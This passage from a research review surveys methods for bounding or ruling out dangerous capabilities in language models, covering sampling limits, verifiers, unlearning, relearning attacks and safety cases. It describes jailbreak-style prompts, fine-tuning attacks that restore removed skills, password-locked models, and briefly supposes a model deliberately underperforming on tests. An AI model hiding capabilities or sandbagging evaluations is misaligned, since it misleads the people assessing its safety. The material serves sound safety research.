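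*Certified Mechanistic Edits* covers only skills that a computer can test for, such as recognizing whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, or adding two numbers modulo 5. Uddin and colleagues stress that real harmful capabilities have no such test, so they describe their work as a proof of concept. They think applying it to real harms first requires a method for deciding whether an output exhibits the capability, and they would accept a method that gives only a probability.

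## Bounding the probability of success

Researchers have proved the absence of a skill only in networks far smaller than any chatbot. For larger models, they can prove limits on how often the model succeeds, because this requires only its outputs or next-token probabilities, not an analysis of its internal layers. They have proved such limits for models with 70 billion parameters, but each limit applies only to a single prompt or to prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution.

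### What an unbroken run of failures establishes

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with an unknown probability p per attempt, and a tester sees it fail n times out of n. If the attempts are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny when p is large. For an upper limit at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the p at which such a run would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

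The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who always uses this rule will set the limit too low in at most 5% of cases.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on p | Successes this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

The true number of successes may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A billion queries is realistic, since people send language models billions a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

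For the same limit on the probability of success, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many attempts. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many. Three million short answers are affordable, but if each attempt is a long job for an AI agent and costs ten dollars, three million attempts cost thirty million dollars.

When some attempts succeed, testers usually use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method that gives lower and upper limits on the probability of success for any number of successes. One success in n attempts raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that splits the allowed 5% chance of error between the two limits, which gives an upper limit of 3.7/n when there are no successes.

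The tester must also fix the number of attempts in advance. A tester who starts again after every success and reports only the run with no successes has not established a bound on the probability of success.

The randomness can come from the model's sampling, the choice of prompt, or both. Angell and colleagues held the prompt fixed and asked five models 313 harmful questions that the models had been trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers per question. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

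Another language model judged the answers, and with so many samples, even rare errors by the judge can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the questions, even if every answer were harmless. For rare events, the judge's error rate can exceed the probability that the tester wants to measure.

### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

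*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) replaces the fixed list of questions in a test set with a program that generates questions at random, so that a sample supports a claim about all the questions the program could produce. Its method, LLMCert-C (originally QuaCer-C), starts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things, such as a drug and a disease it treats. The program picks a few connected links and turns them into a question, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. It adds passages that contain the answer, mixes in misleading ones and may shuffle them. The certificate is a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability that the model correctly answers a question generated this way.

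Chaudhary and colleagues defined nine kinds of medical question and 50 sets of general questions. Their method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-4o. They bounded the probability that a model succeeds because a single failure would refute a certificate that it always succeeds, and people can easily construct a prompt that causes one.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same research group has since used this approach for bias, risks in multi-turn conversations, and agents' choice of tools. The precision of such certificates depends mostly on the number of samples. With 300 prompts and a success rate near one half, the 95% interval is about 12 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to about one point takes about 30,000 prompts.

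A claim that a capability is absent depends on the upper end of the interval, which bounds only the average probability of success over the distribution. Like an average over tasks, this average can be low even when one prompt works every time, and an attacker will look for that prompt.

Randomized smoothing extends a sampled result to inputs that nobody sampled. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a well-known version for images in 2019. In a text version, a filter can judge whether a request of 100 tokens is harmless by looking at many random selections of ten tokens, judging each separately, and taking the majority verdict. If an attacker changes five of the 100 tokens, about 58% of the possible selections contain none of the changed tokens, so the verdict on those stays the same. The vote can therefore shift by at most 42 percentage points. If at least 95% of selections were originally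 judged harmless, at least 53% still are, and the majority holds for every change of five tokens. The 95% is itself a binomial limit from sampling. The guarantee applies to the filter with its random selections, not to the model behind it. It covers only requests that differ in a few tokens from one already tested, and a prompt that brings out a hidden skill may not resemble any of those.

### Adding up answers instead of sampling them

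Estimating a success rate by sampling wastes effort because a model often repeats its most likely answers. It also ignores the exact probability of each answer, which can be computed from the model's weights. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, uses these probabilities to compute lower and upper bounds on the chance that the model gives a forbidden answer to a particular prompt. The true probability must lie between these bounds, so they need no confidence level.

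Take a model with only three tokens: "read", "delete" and a marker that ends the answer. An answer is forbidden if it contains "delete". BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers in which each branch adds a token. The tips of the tree form the frontier. Some tips are harmless, some are forbidden, and some are unsettled because the answer could still go either way. If F is the total probability of the forbidden tips and U that of the unsettled ones, then

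$$F \;\le\; P(\text{forbidden answer}) \;\le\; F + U.$$

The first run of the model gives "read" a probability of 0.7, "delete" 0.2 and the end marker 0.1. The empty answer is harmless and every answer that starts with "delete" is forbidden, so only answers that start with "read" are unsettled. After "read", the model ends with probability 0.8 and writes "read" or "delete" with probability 0.1 each. This adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the harmless probability and 0.07 to the forbidden probability, and leaves 0.07 unsettled for answers that start with "read read". After "read read", the end marker has probability 0.9 and each of the other tokens has probability 0.05.

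| Runs of the model | Still unsettled | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | "read" (0.7) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | "read read" (0.07) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 3 | "read read read" (0.0035) | 0.2735 | 0.277 |

The limits are correct after every run, so BEAVER can stop at any time. It always extends the most likely unfinished answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that extends one unfinished answer per run can bring all of them below a chosen probability in fewer runs. Like α,β-CROWN, BEAVER uses branch and bound, but it divides up the possible answers to one prompt instead of a set of inputs. BEAVER doesn't have to bound the values inside the network, so the only effect of a larger model is that each run takes more compute.

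### More proofs of risk than of safety

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to make the model comply. They called a prompt risky for a model if the probability of a forbidden answer was certainly above 10%, safe if it was certainly at most 10%, and open otherwise. The table shows the total number of each verdict across the five models.

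| Forbidden answer | Longest answer | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks an email address from a known set | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 |
| Contains insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Contains toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 |

On toxicity, BEAVER certified risk in 7.6 times as many prompts as a verifier that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The ratio was only 1.2 on code, and the two verifiers were about equal on email addresses, where a few likely answers account for most of the probability. Verification took about two minutes per prompt for both code and toxicity.

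The 300 prompts are a random sample from a much larger set, so Wadhwa and colleagues could add a Clopper–Pearson interval. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email set are risky for each of the five models. Their introduction extends this figure to all tasks, but the lower bound for the model with the lowest result is 27% on code and 14% on toxicity. The upper ends of these intervals are not upper bounds on the share of risky prompts, because open prompts count as not risky.

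BEAVER certified safety much less often, in 43% of cases for email addresses and about 14% for each of the other tasks. The standard was also low. If a forbidden answer has a probability of 10%, someone who asks seven times is more likely than not to get one.

The numbers are low partly because a model can word a refusal in many ways. To prove that a prompt is safe, BEAVER has to find harmless answers with a total probability of at least 90%, and each wording may contribute very little. In another experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains of thought from two reasoning models and ran BEAVER on the short answers that followed. On the toxicity task, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse in 301 chains, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only one of them.

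A limit of one in a million would require settling all but a millionth of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on code, BEAVER left 39% unsettled after an average of 219 runs, 25% after 1,161 and 15% after 6,126. If that trend continued, reaching one in a million would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as many runs as reaching 15% did. BEAVER also drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to 1% of the probability, and counts them as possibly forbidden. This keeps the limits correct but makes very low ones even harder to reach.

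These answers have at most 32 tokens, about two sentences. A working exploit or a useful laboratory protocol is far longer. The tree grows with every token, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows very rapidly for long answers. Their guarantee also covers only sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, so it does not apply if a user chooses other sampling settings.

### Searching only part of the tree

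A tool can also examine only the likely part of the tree. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats text generation as a random system whose states are partial texts. Model checkers, which are programs that verify such systems, can compute, for example, the probability that a biased word appears within the next ten tokens. To keep the number of states manageable, the method adds tokens at each step in order of likelihood until they account for a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. All other tokens lead to a single "rest" state.

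The result is exact for this reduced process. But if each step keeps 90% of the probability, ten steps keep only about 35%, so a computed probability of zero for a biased word doesn't rule out the word in the other 65%. Adding the probability of the rest states to the computed probability would give a correct upper limit for the full model, but here that limit would be about 65%.

Nazeri and colleagues search only for harmful answers. They compare a model's internal values on harmful and harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm, and use it to decide which branches to explore. They then add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they find. Although the choice of branches is guesswork, the sum can never exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because including any missed answers would only increase the sum.

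In one experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, sampling within a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer, which gave an upper limit of 4.9% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability was at least 6 in 10 million. This refutes a claim that harmful answers are rarer than one in ten million, which sampling would have needed millions of answers to refute. But the two limits are nearly five orders of magnitude apart, the true probability could be anywhere between them, and further searching by this method would not lower the upper limit.

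### Estimates for events too rare to sample

When sampling is too slow and the tree too large, researchers fall back on estimates, which come without a guaranteed limit. One common technique is importance sampling. The tester draws answers from a second model that is more likely to misbehave, and corrects for the difference:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, S(y)\right].$$

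Here p is the probability of an answer y under the original model, q is its probability under the second model, and S is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is a thousand times as likely under the second model as under the original counts as a thousandth of a success.

Angell and colleagues made the second model by steering the original one towards harmful answers. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The estimate is right on average, but in a single experiment it will probably be too low if the original model has a way of misbehaving that the steered one rarely shows. Researchers could not tell this from the result.

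In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events in transformers with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely output, using tokens for which this happens between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs. To measure the actual frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds. They limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

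Two of their methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the token more likely. These performed better than the other two, which extrapolated from the model's internal values. The better of the extrapolation methods splits the vector just before the output into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. It then combines every observed first part with every observed second part, turning 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

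Wu and Hilton, who did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), are still interested in the extrapolation methods because importance sampling needs an example of the rare event. They consider a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, yet treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. A method that needs no examples would suit a capability that testers have failed to elicit. But like ARC's other estimates, it does not account for structure that nobody has noticed, such as a skill that only a password unlocks.

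Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a new method that reaches the rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. They found that for the rarest tokens, methods that search for inputs often give an estimate of exactly zero because the search finds nothing. A developer could mistake this for evidence that the behavior is absent. The new method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

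Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use stages of this kind on models that they can only query, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimate, among other things, how often a prompt triggers an extremely long answer, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. To define a distribution of prompts, they use another model's embeddings to turn random numbers into prompts. The estimated probabilities vary substantially with the model that supplies the embeddings, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use.

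A developer more often wants to know what will happen when a model receives far more queries than it did in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces a behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a forecast probability of about 1.7%, even though the behaviour may never have appeared in testing.

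Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which misses other wordings. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but they point out that attackers may adapt. In their formula, the highest probability rises towards 1 as the number of queries grows, unless the fitted curve is flat. The forecast can therefore support a claim about a certain number of queries, but not that a capability is absent.

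### Prompts, tests and weights that a limit does not cover

Most of these methods limit the probability of success either for one prompt or on average across prompts. A limit for one prompt carries over poorly to others, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A limit on the share of prompts that work is not much better, because there are so many possible prompts. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of a hundred tokens, so even if at most one in a million works, up to 10⁴⁹⁴ could work.

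All the limits also depend on how reliably the test detects success. If it misses half of all successes at random, the true limit after n failures is 6/n instead of 3/n, and a tester can compensate by doubling the number of attempts. But more attempts don't help if the test misses every success of a certain kind, such as answers in a language that the judge can't read.

Finally, each limit holds for one set of weights. In principle, a tester could sample fine-tuning runs just as they sample prompts. If 20 randomly chosen ways of fine-tuning a model all failed to produce a skill, the binomial formula would give an upper limit of 14% on the share of such methods that succeed. Getting this limit below 1% would take about 300 runs. Even then, the limit would apply only to the kinds of fine-tuning the tester thought to include.

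## Experiments on whether a missing capability returns

A limit based on randomly chosen fine-tuning runs gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for a run that restores the skill. A more direct test is to take a model that seems to lack a skill, train it a little as an attacker would, and see whether the skill comes back.

### Skills hidden on purpose

To test whether fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden skills, researchers need models that are known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In programming, a 7-billion-parameter model without the password wrote code as poor as a 1-billion-parameter model's. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without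 using the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving maths problems, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a whole program. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some with a different password. When the testers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes, often recovered most of the skill.

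*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on similar models. Fine-tuning again worked best. Putting examples in the prompt worked fairly well, but changing the model's activations directly did not.

In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning recovered hidden skills less well when the examples were often wrong. This could become a problem if a model's hidden skills exceed those of the people who write the examples. A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which could lead testers to mistake a hidden capability for a missing one.

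### How little training is enough

In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reported that fine-tuning only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit weights can store 1,600 bits, about a fifth of what an arbitrary 500-token text needs. That is hardly enough to teach the model a broad skill, which suggests that most of the skill was already there.

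Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns during fine-tuning. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, and subtract what the final model would lose on the same number of new examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n \, L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*).$$

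Suppose the examples are 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a model that is only guessing loses one bit per question. If the model answers perfectly after the first example, the total is one bit, and the skill was almost certainly latent. If it guesses on the first 5,000 examples and answers perfectly after that, the total is about 5,000 bits. If the answers are random, there is nothing to learn, so the model loses 10,000 bits during training. The final model would also lose 10,000 bits, so the difference is zero.

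*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models and finds that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. The measure could therefore help distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones, which Donoway and colleagues note may look the same before fine-tuning. A low value is good evidence that a skill was latent. However, because the measure depends on the training method, a high value may only mean that the testers chose a poor method.

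### Relearning after unlearning

Developers can try to remove a dangerous skill from a finished model by unlearning. If fine-tuning then restores the skill, it may have still been in the model, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. To distinguish these cases, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made a model unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help anyone guess when an unrelated one did, so any facts that return in the test must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

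The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. For all three unlearning methods tested, the retrained model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This result applies to facts learned in the main training and to unlearning that left other abilities mostly intact. One of the methods was representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles a model's internal values on texts about the unwanted subject and is designed to preserve them on other texts.

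Many newer methods are no more durable. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen methods on questions about invented authors. Twenty examples substantially restored the forgotten answers for every method. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a small number of related texts fully restored the forgotten knowledge, but unrelated texts did not bring it back. In some of its experiments, retraining on biology also restored forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity.

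The best recent unlearning methods resist retraining clearly better than earlier ones. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's test with multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 57.6%. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, but retraining brought it back to 54.6%. With their method, the score fell to 25.9% and rose only to 31.6% after retraining. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which a model's internal values vary most, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Their method instead changes directions in which the values vary less.

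Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that removes one skill, spares related ones and withstands retraining. They stated this goal much like the earlier claim with a budget B, as a limit on the worst-case score across all attacks within that budget and all question formats. They tried removing harmless skills from public models with up to 8 billion parameters, and no method met all three conditions.

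One of the skills targeted for removal was programming in Perl. Editing all the layers of Qwen3-8B cut the share of Perl problems it solved from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, so it was hard to stop before the edit damaged other skills. Editing a single layer worked more gradually, and all five such runs removed about half of the Perl skill without noticeable damage elsewhere. But eight examples were enough to restore at least half of the lost skill in each run.

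Some knowledge was accessible without any retraining. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse certain geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. But when the researchers listed a few candidate answers and asked about each one separately, the models favoured the right answer in about 91% of the cases where it was on the list, compared with 96% for the unedited model.

The number of bits used to store each weight also affects whether a capability returns. Training usually uses 32 bits, but developers often publish 16-bit versions, and the rounding can erase changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In the gentlest retraining that Proud and Fram tried, 82% of the recovered Perl performance disappeared in the 16-bit version. More forceful retraining kept almost all of its gains, so rounding cannot be relied on to stop a capability from returning. But a test on the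 32-bit weights may give the wrong result for the 16-bit model that people download.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Because an unlearned model's weights may still contain the skill, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies an ordinary unlearning method and then trains a new model, from random initial weights, to match the unlearned model's outputs. The new model relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned one. The improvement was smaller, but still clear, when the unlearning method was RMU and the skill was arithmetic.

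This makes sense because the new model learns only from the old model's outputs. Features that survive in the old weights but don't affect the outputs, like those in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' construction, cannot transfer. A skill that still shows in the outputs could transfer, and the unlearned models in Proud and Fram's geography test favoured the right answers. Training a new model also takes far more compute than editing an old one.

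### Models that never saw the material

A developer can instead remove the material before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents among those flagged in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

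O'Brien and colleagues tested for knowledge related to biological threats with multiple-choice questions. They found that always picking the longest answer got 46% right, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. These models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the added safeguards.

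This was the largest such test at the time, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips. Renting the chips for that long cost about a hundred dollars, whereas Wallace and colleagues considered attackers with millions of dollars.

The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them, so filtering gives little protection against a user who has the right documents. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, stopped models from using such passages. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about biology to the training data, but this often improved the models' scores on the test.

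Later work disputes how much of the resistance comes from filtering. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the strictly filtered model with a different procedure. With one setting, the model was still at 48% after 510 steps, but with another it passed their 60% target after about 126 steps.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make the more basic objection that different sets of weights can compute the same function yet respond differently to fine-tuning. When they rewrote the filtered model in an equivalent form, it learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did, reaching 69.3% against 68.9%. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. That seems too strong, because on new questions the filtered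 model still scored 54% against the unfiltered model's 60%, although the gap had been about 15 points before the rewriting. With only three runs of each, though, a six-point gap could be chance.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

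| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering single tokens | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The advantage of suppression grows with model size, which is encouraging, but the absolute numbers are small. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. Filtering alone also looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that a model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style and vocabulary, whereas answering questions about biological threats requires specific facts. By the end of fine-tuning, suppression and single-token filtering performed about equally on medical question-answering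 tests.

### What certified unlearning guarantees

Certified unlearning offers a mathematical guarantee about removed data. Suppose that a developer trains a model on data D with a procedure A, and later wants it to forget a part F. An unlearning procedure U is certified at the level (ε, δ) if, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta,$$

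and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are small, nobody can reliably tell the unlearned model from one retrained without F.

Suppose that 1% of the time, retraining without F produces a model that can do some dangerous task. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, unlearning then produces such a model at most about 1.1% of the time. But if retraining always produces such a model, because the remaining data are enough to learn the task, then unlearning must produce one at least 99.999% of the time. The certificate therefore guarantees that the procedure removed the influence of certain data, but the model may still have the skill if it can be learned from the rest.

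The guarantee carries over to fine-tuning because S can be the set of models that a particular attack would make dangerous. The attack then succeeds about as often on the unlearned model as on one that never saw F. Ordinary unlearning has no comparable guarantee, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that most earlier approximate methods lack theoretical guarantees. But the certificate doesn't establish how hard it is to make the retrained model dangerous, which still has to be tested with experiments like those on filtered models.

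Proofs of certified unlearning typically limit the distance Δ between the unlearned and the retrained weights, then add enough random noise to hide the difference. Limiting the distance usually requires assumptions about the loss, for example that it is smooth and has a single minimum, which is not true of language models. The noise is a problem too. By a standard formula, each weight needs noise with a standard deviation of

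$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Even if the two sets of weights were only 0.01 apart in total, achieving ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 would require adding noise of about 0.1 to every weight. Many weights in language models are only a few hundredths in size, so the noise would ruin the model.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) describes another difficulty, which affects procedures that run for a fixed number of steps and whose guarantees hold whatever weights they start from. Running such a procedure from random weights could produce a model nearly as good as a retrained one, so the procedure can't take much less computation than retraining. The paper presents this as a tension, not a strict impossibility.

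### Attempts to prove a minimum cost

A developer who publishes weights would most like a proof that restoring a skill takes at least a certain amount of effort. Several papers from 2026 prove results toward this goal.

Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much of an unlearned change returns after T steps of retraining. In a direction where the model's internal values have variance σ², the recovered share is about

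$$1 - e^{-c \sigma^2 T},$$

where c is a constant. If one direction recovers 90% in 10 steps, a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs 1,000. This helps explain why their method lasts longer, but the derivation replaces the network with a linear approximation, so it is not a guarantee for a real model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) bounds the delay before a model relearns, under the assumption that the loss is strongly convex. The loss of a neural network is not.

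Yin and colleagues come closest to guaranteeing that a missing capability won't return within a limited number of training steps. They define the margin as how much more likely the correct token is than its strongest rival, on a logarithmic scale. They then bound how far any attacker in a certain class can raise the margin in a given number of steps. If the margin is −15 and the attacker can raise it by at most 10, the correct token remains less likely than its rival. The bound relies on assumptions about training that they support with measurements but don't prove for every model. The number of steps is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because the attacker can choose larger steps.

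Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that a developer can slow fine-tuning without changing a model's outputs. Training adjusts the weights in steps that reduce the loss, and these steps must be tiny where the loss curves sharply. With a loss of ½Lw², where L is the curvature, any step size above 2/L makes the weight w overshoot further each time. A developer can rewrite the network to make this curvature very large. In their experiments, fine-tuning a model protected in this way made it useless before it relearned anything. But they also prove that an attacker who knows enough about this kind of defence can restore fast training, and that the work required grows only linearly with the size of the model. They expect that attackers can also defeat any other defence that works by slowing training.

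Removing every trace of the information does not guarantee that recovering the capability will take some minimum amount of training, either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that reveals nothing about the right answers but recovers in a single step. A simpler example is a network that computes f(x) = wφ(x), where the feature φ(x) is always the right answer, +1 or −1. If w is 0, every output is 0, regardless of the right answer. With squared loss and a step size of 1, a single training step sets w to 1 and makes every answer correct.

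None of these results gives a minimum cost that holds against every way of training a language model.

### Measured costs and the true cost

Without such a proof, developers have to rely on measuring the resources needed to restore a skill. The measured amount is only an upper limit on the minimum needed, because the testers may not have tried the most efficient method. Testers who restore the skill with less than B refute the claim that it stays absent within that budget, but the claim may still be false if every attempt fails or needs more than B.

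A single setting can greatly change how much retraining it takes to undo unlearning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues varied one setting while retraining models that had undergone earlier kinds of unlearning. Retraining eventually undid every method, several of them within 20 to 30 steps. One model was still near its starting score after 510 steps with the least effective setting, but reached the target score after 66 with a better one. Someone who had tried only the least effective setting would have overestimated the number of steps needed at least sevenfold.

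Measurements of how easily retraining restores a capability are more useful for comparing methods. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that, when the attacker had up to 50 examples, its models needed 820 steps to regain 90% of their original performance, compared with 290 for an older method. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every model the same small retraining budget and makes claims only about their ranking, because a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. Even the ranking could change with a different attack, as the dispute over filtered models suggests.

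The number of relearning steps is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time alone doesn't show whether a model had hidden a fact or lost it. Glarou and Jaggi divide each step count by that of a model with filtering alone, which shows what suppression adds. A decision about release instead requires a comparison with the number needed when starting from another public model.

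Some missing capabilities return without any training. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) found that an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 32.4% to 67.0% when software managed its notes and kept it working after it would have given up.

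## What developers offer in place of proof

Developers release models without proof that a capability is missing, and without a guarantee that restoring it would take some minimum effort. Instead, they offer test results and an argument that a model with those results isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineers in safety-critical industries call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

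### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four reasons a developer could give for thinking a model won't cause a catastrophe. The model may be unable to cause one, control measures may be strong enough to prevent one, or the model may be trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to credible AI advisers. Inability is the simplest reason because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on safeguards that could fail. It is also the main one available to a developer who publishes the weights.

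*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument, in which the developer lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. The paper presents the sketch only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* develops such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes how someone might cause harm, derives proxy tasks from that description, decides how to test the model on them, and connects the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. Developers already argue this way, but they often don't state the connecting steps.

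The following example uses invented numbers to show all the steps. The elicitation margin is an allowance for attackers who get better performance from the model than the testers did.
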